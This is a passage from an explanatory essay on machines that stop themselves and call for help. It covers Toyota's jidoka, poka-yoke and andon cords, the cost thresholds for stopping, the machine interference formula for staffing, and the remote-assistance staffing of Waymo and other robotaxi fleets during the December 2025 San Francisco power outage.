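Repetition can also make people stop investigating. In an example from Google, a fault in an external system triggers the same alert three times in a week. When the alert arrives a fourth time that week, the on-call engineer will be strongly tempted to assume the same cause. Grouping identical log entries carries the same risk, so it makes sense to investigate a few of them from scratch.

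The symptom may also appear at a different machine from the cause. In another of Müller and Oehm's examples, yoghurt splashes onto the rim of a cup during filling, and the lid then fails to seal properly at the next stage. A mechanic who inspects the sealing machine may find nothing wrong with it.

Such leaks are usually invisible and don't stop the sealing machine, so its log could show weeks without an intervention while leaking cups leave the plant. Few interventions are a sign of health only if a fault would have stopped the machine or someone would have noticed it.

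To find out, someone has to test the product directly, and a small sample is likely to miss a rare defect. If 1% of cups leak, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no leaking cups. The plant would need to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Instruments also need direct checks. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and someone would have had to check the valve itself to find out.

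## How to make a machine stop and call for help

In the carton-packing machine's log, the labels drifted off centre at 09:11, and only the person watching noticed. For that person to be able to leave, the machine has to detect the drift, stop and call someone back. Building this takes seven steps, and if any of them fails, the person may have to go back to watching the machine.

| Step | What to build | Who acts | How it fails |
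|---|---|---|---|
| Define normal | A written limit for the label's position | Engineers, with the operators | The limit is vague, or wrong for some products |
| Detect the abnormality | A switch, gauge or camera that checks each carton | The machine, or a worker on a manual line | The check misses real drift or rejects good cartons |
| Stop | A control that halts the machine | The machine, or a worker with a cord or button | The stop comes too late, or halfway through a job |
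| Signal | A light, a sound and a board showing the location | The machine | Nobody can see it, or it is on so often that nobody looks |
| Restore | Instructions for clearing the fault and removing bad cartons | The operator or a team leader | Nobody comes, or someone restarts without checking |
| Find the root cause | A record of each stop, and time to study it | Team leaders, maintenance staff and engineers | People treat the restart as the solution |
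| Prevent recurrence | A new part, setting or cleaning routine | Whoever is responsible for the machine's standards | Nobody writes the change down, and it gets lost |

### Defining normal and checking for it

Suppose the customer accepts labels up to 2 mm off centre. A machine that stops only when a label is more than 2 mm off has already spoiled a carton, so an engineer would set a tighter stopping limit, perhaps 1.5 mm. The engineer also needs to test the limit on every product, because a limit that suits a large carton may stop the machine constantly on a small one.

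The check can be as simple as a pin that enters a hole only if the hole is deep enough. A photoelectric cell or a camera can check without touching the part. Contact devices such as pins wear and bend. Cameras can inspect more features, but they may reject good parts when the lens gets dusty or the light changes.

Toyota's engineers call a device that prevents or catches a mistake a poka-yoke, from the Japanese for avoiding a blunder. The industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo, who developed the idea in the 1960s, sorted the devices by whether they check a physical feature of the part, the number of times an action happens, or the order of the steps. A counter on a welding gun, for example, can show that a worker has made only 11 of 12 welds. Some devices need no electronics. In one factory, workers assembling a small switch often forgot to put a spring under a button. Shingo had them place two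 springs in a holder before starting each switch, so a spring still in the holder showed them that they had left one out.

Shingo also distinguished devices that warn a worker from devices that stop the process. Toyota links a poka-yoke to an electric screwdriver, and a red lamp lights if a screw is loose. A lamp is enough there because the worker is holding the screwdriver. An unattended machine would keep producing bad cartons with the lamp lit.

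The check should be as close as possible to the operation that can go wrong. If 600 cartons are waiting between the labeller and the camera, the camera detects the drift 600 cartons late. Kim and Gershwin (2005), in *Integrated quality and quantity modeling of a production line*, found cases in which a larger stock of parts between machines reduces the output of good parts. Stock usually helps, because it keeps one machine supplied while another is down. A factory that relies on a check further down the line therefore has to balance the two effects.

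### Why the machine need not repair itself

Shingo counted 23 stages between purely manual and fully automatic work. A fully automatic machine has to detect its own problems and correct them, for example by clearing its own jams, and Shingo thought the correcting cost too much. He estimated that a machine that detects a problem and stops, leaving the repair to a person, gets 90% of the benefit of full automation.

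The loom calculation has a similar result, since the halting device alone freed 48 of the weaver's 60 minutes, or 80% of the possible saving. A halting device saves less time if the machine stops too often for its operator to leave it.

Shingo's 90% seems to be a judgement about fairly reliable machines that are expensive to repair. It may not hold for software, where restarting a crashed program automatically takes almost no effort. But automatic restarts can hide a fault for months unless someone counts them.

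Engineers can also build a self-stopping machine in small steps. Miller's *The 5 Steps to Building Jidoka Equipment* lists automatic processing, feeding, stopping, return to the starting position and unloading, in that order. A person still loads and starts the machine. Miller recommends adding one step at a time to keep the equipment simple and cheap, because many ready-made machines take several steps at once.

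### How sure the machine should be before it stops

No check is perfect, so someone has to decide how likely a fault must be before the machine stops. Suppose a stop costs C in lost output and the operator's time. Running on with a real fault costs a further L, on top of the stop that the fault will force later anyway. If the probability of a real fault is p, stopping now costs C whether or not the fault is real, while running on costs p(L + C) on average. Stopping is cheaper when

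p > C/(L + C).

If a machine makes 60 cartons a minute and nobody would notice the drift for another ten minutes, it would spoil 600 cartons. At $2 each, L is $1,200. If a stop costs $60, the threshold is 60/1,260, or about 5%, so the machine should stop even when the alarm is probably false. At this threshold there are 20 false stops for each real one, and those 20 cost $1,200 in total, which is what the real one saves.

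L depends heavily on where the product goes next. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) explains that if there is a second inspection, it can catch what an automatic check misses, so false alarms may matter more because they waste good product. If the product leaves the factory straight after the check, missed defects may matter more. For example, contamination missed in a test for dangerous bacteria could put a customer in hospital.

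The machine can often avoid needless stops by waiting to see whether the camera rejects the next carton too. If the camera wrongly rejects one good carton in 1,000, a machine that stops at the first rejection will stop needlessly about every 17 minutes. If it waits for two rejections in a row, and the camera's errors are independent, it will stop needlessly about once every 278 hours. When the drift is real, waiting spoils one more carton, which costs $2.

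Independence is a strong assumption, though. If dust on the lens makes the camera reject every carton, a second rejection adds no information. Waiting is also a bad idea if the next cycle could wreck the machine.

### What false stops cost

The threshold formula assumes that someone looks for the fault each time the machine stops. An operator who has found nothing wrong at 10 of the last 11 stops will be tempted to press restart without looking. With 10 false stops for each real fault, the false stops cost $600 and catching the fault saves $1,200. If the operator restarts without looking half the time, the average saving falls to $600, and the device saves nothing overall unless those restarts are much cheaper than proper ones. A factory should therefore aim for far fewer false stops than the formula allows.

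Many factories use control charts, which plot the average of each small sample against set limits. With the usual limits, about 0.27% of samples from a healthy process fall outside them by chance, causing false alarms. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) applies this rate to a factory that takes 30 samples an hour and gets one false alarm about every 12.3 hours of production. Twenty such charts would give one about every 37 minutes. False alarms may also be more common than the theory predicts.

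Even that calculation assumes independent, normally distributed samples. In the real factory, successive measurements were correlated. Standard charts would have stopped production far more often than the factory's own rules did, so the researchers rejected them.

*RESCUE* (2026) examines the same problem in monitors that interrupt robots that seem to be failing. One monitor raised an alarm when a robot went too long without progress. The researchers tuned it to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but its actual rate was well above break-even in both main tests. The false alarms came at about the 62nd step of runs that would have succeeded in an average of 116 or 129 steps, so they interrupted these runs about halfway through.

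In another test, with a weakened robot that failed more often, the monitor's false-alarm rate was low enough that it would have broken even if it had caught every failure in time. It still cost more than it saved, because it missed some failures and caught others late. A factory choosing a monitor should check both its false-alarm rate and how much it would have saved on past runs.

### Whether to stop at the first bad part

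Toyota's principle is to stop the machine at once, and its supporters argue that this improves both quality and output. Kim and Gershwin, in *Quality and Quantity Modeling of a Production Line*, accept this for lasting faults. If a tool breaks, the following parts will probably be bad until someone replaces it, so an immediate stop saves material and machine time. But some defects occur at random, perhaps because of small changes in temperature. A random defect doesn't make the next part more likely to be bad, so stopping the machine loses output without preventing further defects.

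Most machines have defects of both sorts, and a single bad part doesn't show which sort it is. Kim (2005), in *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line*, compared two rules in a mathematical model of two machines with a store of parts between them. One rule stops a machine at the first bad part, and the other stops it only after two in a row.

A machine can be set to stop at its first bad part or to wait until it makes two in a row. If a healthy machine makes a good part with probability π, it stops on average once every 1/(1 − π) parts under the first rule and once every (2 − π)/(1 − π)² parts under the second. At 99.7% good parts, that is once every 333 parts under the first rule and about once every 111,000 under the second, so waiting for a second bad part removes nearly all the needless stops. If a lasting fault makes every part bad, waiting also means the machine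 makes one extra bad part each time such a fault occurs.

In Kim's main example, a lasting fault began on about one cycle in 100, and stopping at the first bad part gave more good output only if a healthy machine made at least about 99.7% good parts. The threshold formula gives nearly the same answer. Kim puts a typical repair in the car industry at about five cycles, so a stop loses five parts of output, while waiting risks one extra bad part. Stopping is therefore better only if the chance that a bad part comes from a lasting fault is above 5/(1 + 5), or 83%. With lasting faults on ten cycles in 1,000, the chance equals that threshold when random defects occur on two cycles in 1,000 (10/12). Stopping and waiting therefore give equal good output when a healthy machine makes 99.8% good parts, which is close to the figure from Kim's fuller model.

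Kim concludes that stopping at the first bad part is probably close to the best policy at Toyota, whose standard processes make more than 99.99% good parts. This seems right unless lasting faults are very rare. At 99.99%, the threshold formula favours waiting if these faults begin on fewer than about one cycle in 2,000, because a single bad part is then too likely to be a random defect.

The model assumes perfect inspection, which makes immediate stopping look better than it would be in practice. It also measures only good output and leaves out anything engineers learn from a stop, which makes immediate stopping look worse. For example, an engineer who finds a worn bearing while the evidence is fresh may prevent hundreds of later defects.

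Stopping the line can also be the better choice in other models. Li and Blumenfeld (2005), working at General Motors, found in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* that stopping the line to solve problems works better when repairs are short. Shin and Min (2001), in *On the effectiveness of on‐line repair policy*, compared stopping the line for repairs with repairing products away from it, and calculated that stopping can save substantial sums. These results depend on the costs and repair times in the models, so a factory would have to use its own figures.

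### The andon cord and the fixed-position stop

On a line where people do the work, a worker takes the place of the sensor. Pulling the andon cord calls a team leader, and usually the line keeps moving. Toyota's 1992 booklet on its production system, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes, calls the arrangement a "fixed-position stop". It works as follows:

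1. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord.
2. A numbered lamp lights up on a large board, and the team leader goes to that workstation.
3. If the two of them solve the problem in time, they pull the cord again and the line never stops.
4. Otherwise, the line stops at the next fixed position, which is the end of one complete job.

After a worker pulls the cord, the leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line stops, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which takes the timing from *The Toyota Way Fieldbook* by Liker and Meier. The manufacturing website AllAboutLean says it may take the leader about 15 seconds to reach the operator. The leader then has at most about 15 seconds to fix the problem, and the line may stop before the leader even arrives. Workers therefore need to pull the cord as soon as they suspect trouble, and engineers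 need to make common problems quick to fix.

The line waits until the end of a job to stop, because everyone is then between tasks. Stopping people mid-task could cause new mistakes, such as a bolt left partly tightened. Workers also need time to get back in step after even a short stop, much as cars at a green light start one after another.

A stop affects only part of the plant. In *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, an MIT teaching case, Flinchbaugh divides the assembly line into segments of 33 workstations, with room for 15 vehicles between segments. At 103 seconds per vehicle, a full buffer can supply the next segment for about 26 minutes. Flinchbaugh assumes, based on Toyota data, one line stop for every 550 completed jobs. If that is the rate at each workstation, a segment will stop about every half-hour. The plant in this design still produces for 92% of the available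 time.

Calling for help works only if a leader is free to come. According to AllAboutLean, Toyota has one leader for every four or five operators, while many Western plants have one for every 20 to 30 or more. Flinchbaugh's teams have six to ten members. Suppose each operator calls once every 40 minutes and each call takes a minute. A leader with five operators spends about eight minutes an hour on calls. A leader with 25 spends about 38 minutes, so well over half of the calls will come while the leader is helping someone else.

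### When nobody pulls the cord

Miller writes in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* that Toyota's Kentucky plant has reported about 5,000 pulls of the andon cord a day for 2,000 vehicles, or 2.5 per vehicle. A 2007 BBC report, cited in Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), gave a lower figure of about 2,000 pulls a week at the same plant, compared with two a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan.

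At 5,000 pulls a day, a five-day week would have 25,000 pulls, more than twelve times the BBC's figure. The two counts may come from different years or cover different parts of the plant. Even the lower count is a thousand times Ford's, and it is hard to believe that Ford had only a thousandth as many problems. Ohno held that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad, and we can't tell which from the number of pulls alone.

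The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. In a more detailed explanation, Liker told Lean Blog that Ford had spent a couple of years working with former Toyota employees and had created team leaders to answer the calls. Its finance department then compared the plant with a sister plant that had no such leaders, and said the role might be cut if it didn't prove worthwhile. Liker thinks the system would have worked with more time, but acknowledges that he can't prove it. The comparison may well have been unfair, since a budget shows the cost of team leaders immediately but doesn't show the defects they prevent.

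Workers face a similar imbalance. A worker who pulls the cord draws attention at once and may annoy a supervisor, while a defect that gets through becomes someone else's problem later. In the threshold formula, this worker's L is close to zero but C is not, so the threshold is close to 100% and the worker stays silent unless almost certain of a fault. The company's threshold may be 5%. A supervisor who thanks workers for false alarms lowers their C, which does more to close the gap than a rule telling everyone to stop the line.

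The pressure to keep going persists. For Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), Mark Graban, a consultant and former General Motors engineer, read about 60 online reviews by employees at three Ford plants. Several described pressure to keep the line running or to put quantity before quality, though Graban warns that the sample is too small and unsystematic to establish how the plants operate. He also found a 2019 review from Hino, a truck maker that Toyota controlled at the time, in which an employee wrote that team leaders were usually covering a workstation and so weren't available to help. In a plant like that, workers can pull the cord, but usually no team leader is free to respond.

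Operators soon stop calling when help is slow. According to Ballé's *Will a real andon system bring the factory to a full stop?* (2017), requests usually overwhelm the local managers, response times lengthen and people give up on the button. Graban came across a hospital whose "stop the line" reports went to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes switched to voicemail. Liker and Meier advise companies to have people in place to respond before introducing line stops.

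Ohno began by making it easy for workers to stop the machines. Miller recounts that Ohno told assembly-line workers at Toyota's Motomachi factory to shut the machines off if they felt tired, so that their supervisors would have to find out what was tiring them.

### Using a stop to find the cause

After the restart, someone still has to trace the cause with the tests for maintenance, design and work design, and then change the standard so that the fault doesn't recur. Miller quotes a saying attributed to Ohno that any problem found by stopping the line should be fixed by the next morning.

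Ballé describes an electronics company that at first had too many defects to stop for each one. Its machines rejected occasional bad components and stopped only after about ten in a row. When the company's director of lean production proposed stopping at every defect, maintenance staff objected that the plant would halt. The director asked them to try this on just three machines for a week and do nothing but solve the problems that came up.

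By the end, the three machines could stop at every defect and still run at their normal pace. The team moved on to the next three and eventually covered the whole hall. Ballé reports that quality and running time improved spectacularly, but gives no figures. The result fits Kim's model, in which stopping at the first bad part is worthwhile only on machines that rarely make one by chance. The company made its machines good enough for this strict rule by applying it to a few at a time, with enough people to respond.

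A new Toyota assembly line follows a similar course, according to AllAboutLean. It probably stands still more than it runs in the first weeks, then approaches normal efficiency within a few months. A factory that judged the method by the first weeks would abandon it. What people do while the line is down also matters. Guides at Toyota's truck plant in San Antonio told visitors that workers used stoppages for improvement work, or stayed on for paid overtime. A worker at Ford's Louisville plant complained about having to stand around until maintenance arrived.

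### Faults that trigger nothing

An automatic stop responds only to what it measures. A camera that checks only the position of a label will pass a carton with the wrong label if the label is correctly placed. Adding a check for each known fault helps, but every new check adds false alarms, and none covers a fault nobody has thought of.

The stopping device can also fail without warning. If the camera cable breaks and the controller treats a missing signal as normal, the machine will keep running without protection. Engineers can instead make the machine run only while it receives a signal that the camera is working. That would not catch a camera stuck on "good", so someone can also send a carton with a deliberately crooked label through the machine at the start of each shift and check that it stops. An automatic stop that relied on the false valve reading at Milford Haven would have been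 wrong too.

### Systems with no safe place to stop

A halted loom does no harm while it waits for the weaver, but some systems become more dangerous when they stop. Some chemical reactions give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. If a controller responds to a fault by switching everything off, the cooling pump and the stirrer stop while the reaction continues. A car that stops suddenly in a motorway lane may avoid one hazard but create a worse one. Software, including AI systems that act on live data, can have the same problem, for instance when it halts halfway through moving money between accounts.

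Engineers then have to design a safe state for the system to move to. A chemical plant might cut off the raw material, keep the cooling running and add a substance that stops the reaction. An automated car might slow down and pull over. In both cases, part of the system has to keep working after the fault, so the design needs backup power, spare equipment or a person who can take over in time. The assembly line's fixed-position stop is a milder version, in which the line runs for a few more seconds to reach a better place to halt.

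The threshold formula still applies, but C now includes the danger of stopping. If a needless stop would do as much harm as running on with a real fault, C equals L and the threshold rises from 5% to 50%. If it would do three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. At thresholds this high, the controller will let many real faults continue. A milder step taken early, such as reducing speed while calling for help, may work better because it has a lower C and gives someone time to respond.

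## How many machines one person can look after

Once machines stop themselves and signal that they need attention, one person can look after several. But if each loom needs 12 minutes of repairs an hour, a weaver can fully serve five only if their stops never overlap. When two overlap, the second loom stands idle while the weaver repairs the first. Engineers call this loss machine interference, and a standard formula estimates its size.

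### The machine interference formula

The formula uses the number of machines, N, the average time a machine runs between stops, and the average time an operator takes to clear a stop. An intervention log gives both times, with the running time recorded as the mean time between assists. The clearing time should start when the operator arrives, because the formula calculates the waiting time separately. Let r be the clearing time divided by the running time.

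Sztrik (2016), in *Basic Queueing Theory*, derives the result by following the number of machines that are down. When k machines are down, only the other N − k can stop. Over a long period, the number down must rise from k − 1 to k as often as it falls back again, which gives

P(k) = (N − k + 1) × r × P(k − 1),

where P(k) is the share of time that k machines are down. Applying this rule repeatedly, and requiring the shares to add up to one, gives

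P(0) = 1 / [1 + Nr + N(N − 1)r² + … + N!rᴺ].

P(0) is the share of time when every machine is running, so the operator is busy for the remaining 1 − P(0). In the long run, the operator must also clear stops as fast as the machines produce them, and therefore

share of time each machine runs = (1 − P(0)) / (N × r).

Suppose ten machines each run for 30 minutes between stops and take two minutes to clear, so r is 1/15. The terms in the square brackets add up to 2.437, which makes P(0) 41%. The operator is busy 59% of the time and each machine runs 88% of the time. If an operator were always free, each machine would run for 30 minutes in every 32, or 94% of the time, so interference reduces running time by about five percentage points. The reduction is much larger for the weaver with five looms, where each loom would run 64% of the time instead of 80%.

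A manager may give five more machines to an operator who looks underused because they are busy only 59% of the time. The operator will then be busy 82% of the time, but each machine will run only 82% of the time. In general, giving a repairer more machines raises the repairer's utilisation and lowers the machines' efficiency (*Machine-repairmen problem*, lecture notes from Eindhoven). The right balance depends on what an idle machine costs compared with an idle person.

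### How poor upkeep becomes a request for more staff

Now suppose nobody cleans the ten machines for some months, and they begin to stop after every ten minutes of running. The table shows what happens. The rows with more than one operator use an extension of the formula.

| Machines | Running time between stops | Operators | Time each operator is busy | Time each machine runs | Average wait for an operator |
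|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 min | 1 | 59% | 88% | 1.9 min |
| 15 | 30 min | 1 | 82% | 82% | 4.6 min |
| 10 | 10 min | 1 | 98% | 49% | 8.4 min |
| 10 | 10 min | 2 | 76% | 76% | 1.2 min |
| 10 | 10 min | 3 | 55% | 82% | 0.2 min |

When the machines were clean, one operator kept them running 88% of the time. Now that they are dirty, they run 49% of the time, the operator never rests, and four machines are typically waiting for attention. The line looks understaffed to the manager, and hiring a second operator does raise running time to 76%. But even ten operators couldn't restore the original 88%, because a machine that runs for ten minutes and takes two to clear can run at most 83% of the time.

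The shortage of staff is real, but poor maintenance causes it. The guide on leanmanufacturing.online describes the same effect, with lines that need more people than planned and operators who can manage only ten machines when in theory they should manage 15.

### What the formula assumes

The Swedish telephone engineer Conny Palm published the model in 1947, and H. Ashcroft followed in 1950 with a version in which every stop takes the same time to clear. Palm's version assumes times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. According to the Eindhoven notes, only the average running time affects the result, however the individual times vary. The pattern of clearing times matters in theory, but in *The Economic Assignment of Men to Machines*, Nagachandran (1976) simulated several patterns and found no statistically significant difference.

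Walking between machines takes time too, and a factory can allow for it by adding it to the clearing time. Nagachandran recommends arranging machines in a layout as close to square as possible to keep the walks short.

The more important assumptions are that someone notices every stop at once and that the machines stop independently of each other. A machine that fails without anyone noticing counts as running, so a line full of badly labelled cartons could score 88%. The formula also allows no time for monitoring. The operator in the first row has 41% of the shift free, but that time comes in unpredictable pieces and has to be enough to monitor ten machines. If stops are not independent, the longest wait can be much longer than the average, as happened with a fleet of driverless taxis in December 2025.

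### Answering a vehicle, driving it and riding in it

People supervise driverless vehicles in several ways, which need very different numbers of staff.

A remote assistant responds to a query from the vehicle. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that its assistants can only give information or advice, and that the truck acts on that input only when it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's assistants can also approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. One assistant can serve many vehicles, so this work resembles that of the operator with ten machines.

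A remote driver controls a vehicle's movement from a distance and can attend to only one vehicle at a time. In its reply to Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla said it allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. A safety monitor rides in the vehicle and watches the road for the whole trip, so each vehicle needs its own monitor. Motional typically operates with this in-person supervision, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office. Most of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still had a safety driver in the front passenger seat in 2026, according to a news article reposted on techyes.pages.dev.

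The line between advising a vehicle and driving it is disputed. Waymo, the largest American operator, says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped vehicle to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, the company had never used the tool outside training. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo vehicle asking for help could count for a few tens of seconds as one that a person has to supervise. This classification matters for the law, but staffing depends on how often vehicles ask for help and how long each request occupies someone.

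### What the staffing figures show

Waymo's *Advice, not control*, published on 17 February 2026, gives the newest official figures. About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though some vehicles will have been parked or charging. The 70 agents do not include the people who clean, repair and retrieve the vehicles. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

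Waymo's agents work as a pool, so any free agent with the right certificate can take the next request. Pooling reduces waiting. In an example from the Eindhoven notes, a factory has 60 machines and ten repairers. It makes 35.3 parts a day if each repairer looks after six machines, and 39.7 if all ten share the 60 machines.

Human Progress argues that 70 agents could cover 3,000 vehicles only if the vehicles handled the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio rules out continuous remote driving, but it is consistent with a wide range of request rates. The fleet gives about 2,400 rides an hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 3.5 per ride. The ratio is also consistent with one request every 50 rides, which would leave the agents waiting nearly all the time.

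Only the request rate would settle this, and all seven companies Markey asked refused to disclose it. Waymo said that requests per mile have fallen materially, without giving a figure, and that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These figures are shares of the total, so they show that the mix has changed but not whether requests have become less frequent.

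Published information on response times is almost as vague. Waymo says its vehicles get an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average but gives no worst case. It does publish the delay in sending a signal one way, typically 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, but that doesn't include the wait for a free agent, which could be minutes.

The interference formula would count a request as cleared even if the answer was wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

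### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a vehicle sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for the answer.

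According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the company detected dark traffic signals from about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm, it began calling some vehicles back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above usual, answers slowed, and some vehicles stood at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

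Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and over 96% of these ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons such as a congested merge. The total also leaves out delays shorter than two minutes.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a harsher account. It reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the remaining 4% of stops. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and vehicles blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long disabled vehicles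 had obstructed traffic.

The published figures don't fully explain the backlog. If the vehicles had asked about every one of the 7,000 signals they crossed, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents could have finished the 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. Either the requests came in a very short burst, or they took far longer than usual to answer, or only some of the agents could take them. Waymo describes a "concentrated spike" but has not said how many requests it contained.

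Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation partly supports this. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and said after the outage that it was adapting them to its current scale. Its cars could generally cross dark signals, but some were waiting for permission under a procedure that had worked in smaller outages. The problem was largely in the design of the work. More agents would have shortened the queue, but many of the checks were probably unnecessary.

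### When one cause stops many machines

The interference formula would not have shown Waymo the risk of many machines stopping at once. Suppose a dip in the power supply simultaneously stops all ten machines in the first example. If each takes exactly two minutes to clear, the last one waits 18 minutes for the operator, and the average wait is nine minutes instead of 1.9. If this happens once in a 40-hour week, it adds only ten stops to the usual 700 or so. The average running time hardly changes, and the formula still gives almost the same result for one operator.

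A larger fleet needs fewer agents per vehicle on an ordinary day, but this leaves each agent with more vehicles to help when many stop at the same time. Suppose 1% of vehicles need help at any moment. In a fleet of 100, that is one vehicle on average but occasionally three or four, so the company needs about four agents to answer nearly every request immediately. In a fleet of 10,000, it is 100 vehicles on average and rarely more than 130, so 130 agents are enough, which is a third as many per vehicle. If a blackout stops a third of each fleet, the smaller one has about eight stopped vehicles per agent and the larger one has about 26.

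Waymo's fleet had reached roughly 4,000 vehicles by October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants 20,000 within 14 months. At the February 2026 ratio of agents to vehicles, a fleet that size would need about 470 agents on duty. If requests per mile keep falling, Waymo could manage with fewer agents on an ordinary day, but it would then have less capacity for a surge.

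Stanford CIS noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to move particular vehicles first, which is difficult if agents deal with each vehicle separately. A robotaxi in a traffic jam may still be unable to move after an agent has responded to it, whereas clearing a machine on a factory floor at least gets that machine running.

The same event may also cut off the people who are supposed to help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block the way after an earthquake, flood or fire.

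Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces the number of requests. It told the city that it had added a system for deciding which problems to deal with first, and more training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

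Marking a region is probably the most useful of these, because one decision can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. But it helps only with power cuts. The next problem to affect many vehicles at once could be a flooded district or a faulty software update, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles, by then in 15 American cities, keep meeting situations for which they have no prepared response. Waymo could make the alert more widely useful by extending it to any sudden rise in requests.

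### Fewer stops, faster clearing, reserve staff or a safe way to wait

For ordinary, independent stops, the formula gives the same benefit whether stops become rarer or are cleared faster, because only the ratio r matters. If the neglected machines still stop every ten minutes but the operator can clear each stop in 40 seconds, they run 88% of the time again. Faster clearing is often cheaper to arrange, for example by keeping tools and spare parts beside the machine. However, the operator still has three times as many interruptions, and a remote agent who hurries may give more wrong answers.

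Reserve staff are expensive because they have little to do on a normal day. The factory would need four operators to reach every machine within four minutes when all ten stop together, and each operator would be busy about 16% of the time. It could instead train people with other duties to help in a surge, as long as the same event doesn't keep them busy elsewhere.

A company can also reduce the number of machines in use. Zoox says it monitors its remote staff's workload and, if they become overloaded, will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more people or transfer work to another centre. Waymo did something similar when it suspended its service, but only about 55 minutes after the requests had surged.

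If stopped machines can wait without doing harm, the company needs far fewer people in reserve. Aurora requires that its trucks stay safe if a remote assistant fails to answer for any reason, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's vehicles can look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection, but during the outage some stayed at the junction waiting for a late answer. A time limit on the wait, after which the vehicle parks or takes another route, would cover both lost connections and late answers. This would be harder in a crowded city than on a freeway with a hard shoulder, because the vehicle has to find somewhere to stop while traffic can still move.

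## Letting operators fix the faults they watch for

The staffing formula assumes that whoever reaches a stopped machine can fix it. In many factories, an operator is already beside the machine when it stops but isn't allowed to repair it, so they call an engineer and wait.

Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, distinguished two ways of dividing the work. Under specialist control, which was more common, operators run and monitor a machine while engineers and other specialists deal with its problems. Under operator control, operators deal with most of the problems themselves.

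The division between operating and repairing machines is older than most automatic machines. In the early twentieth century, Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" separated maintenance, planning and quality control from production, and split production into narrow, repetitive jobs. Attewell, Huey and colleagues (1995) explain in *Emerging Technologies in Work Design* that this suited the aim of faster work but left workers as little discretion as possible. Operators in these jobs still made things, but once a machine takes over production and an engineer does the repairs, the operator has little to do except watch.

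In the staffing example, one person cleared the two-minute stops on ten neglected machines, and each machine ran 49% of the time. If that person is an engineer and each machine also has an operator who may only watch, the line employs 11 people and the machines still run 49% of the time. If the operators could clear stops as fast as the engineer, the machines would run 83% of the time. Even operators who took ten minutes over a two-minute job would keep the machines running about as much as the engineer does, because a stopped machine would otherwise spend most of those ten minutes waiting for the engineer.

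Offices had a similar problem. Attewell and colleagues describe insurance companies where a claim passed through a chain of departments, each with its own backlog. A department might allow itself a week for its part, so a claim often took weeks. When companies linked their databases, one clerk could handle an order from the credit check to the invoice.

### Quicker repairs or fewer faults

Wall and colleagues expected operator control to improve both performance and well-being. They tested this by studying a job redesign for operators of computer-controlled assembly machines. The operators learned basic maintenance and fault correction, and took over most of the problems that specialists had handled. Downtime fell, especially on "high-variance" machines, which had the most varied problems. The operators also found the work more satisfying in itself and felt less pressure, although they had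 more to do.

Downtime could have fallen because nobody had to wait for an engineer, or because operators who understood the machines prevented some of the faults. A factory can tell these apart by splitting its downtime into two factors:

total downtime = number of stops × average downtime per stop.

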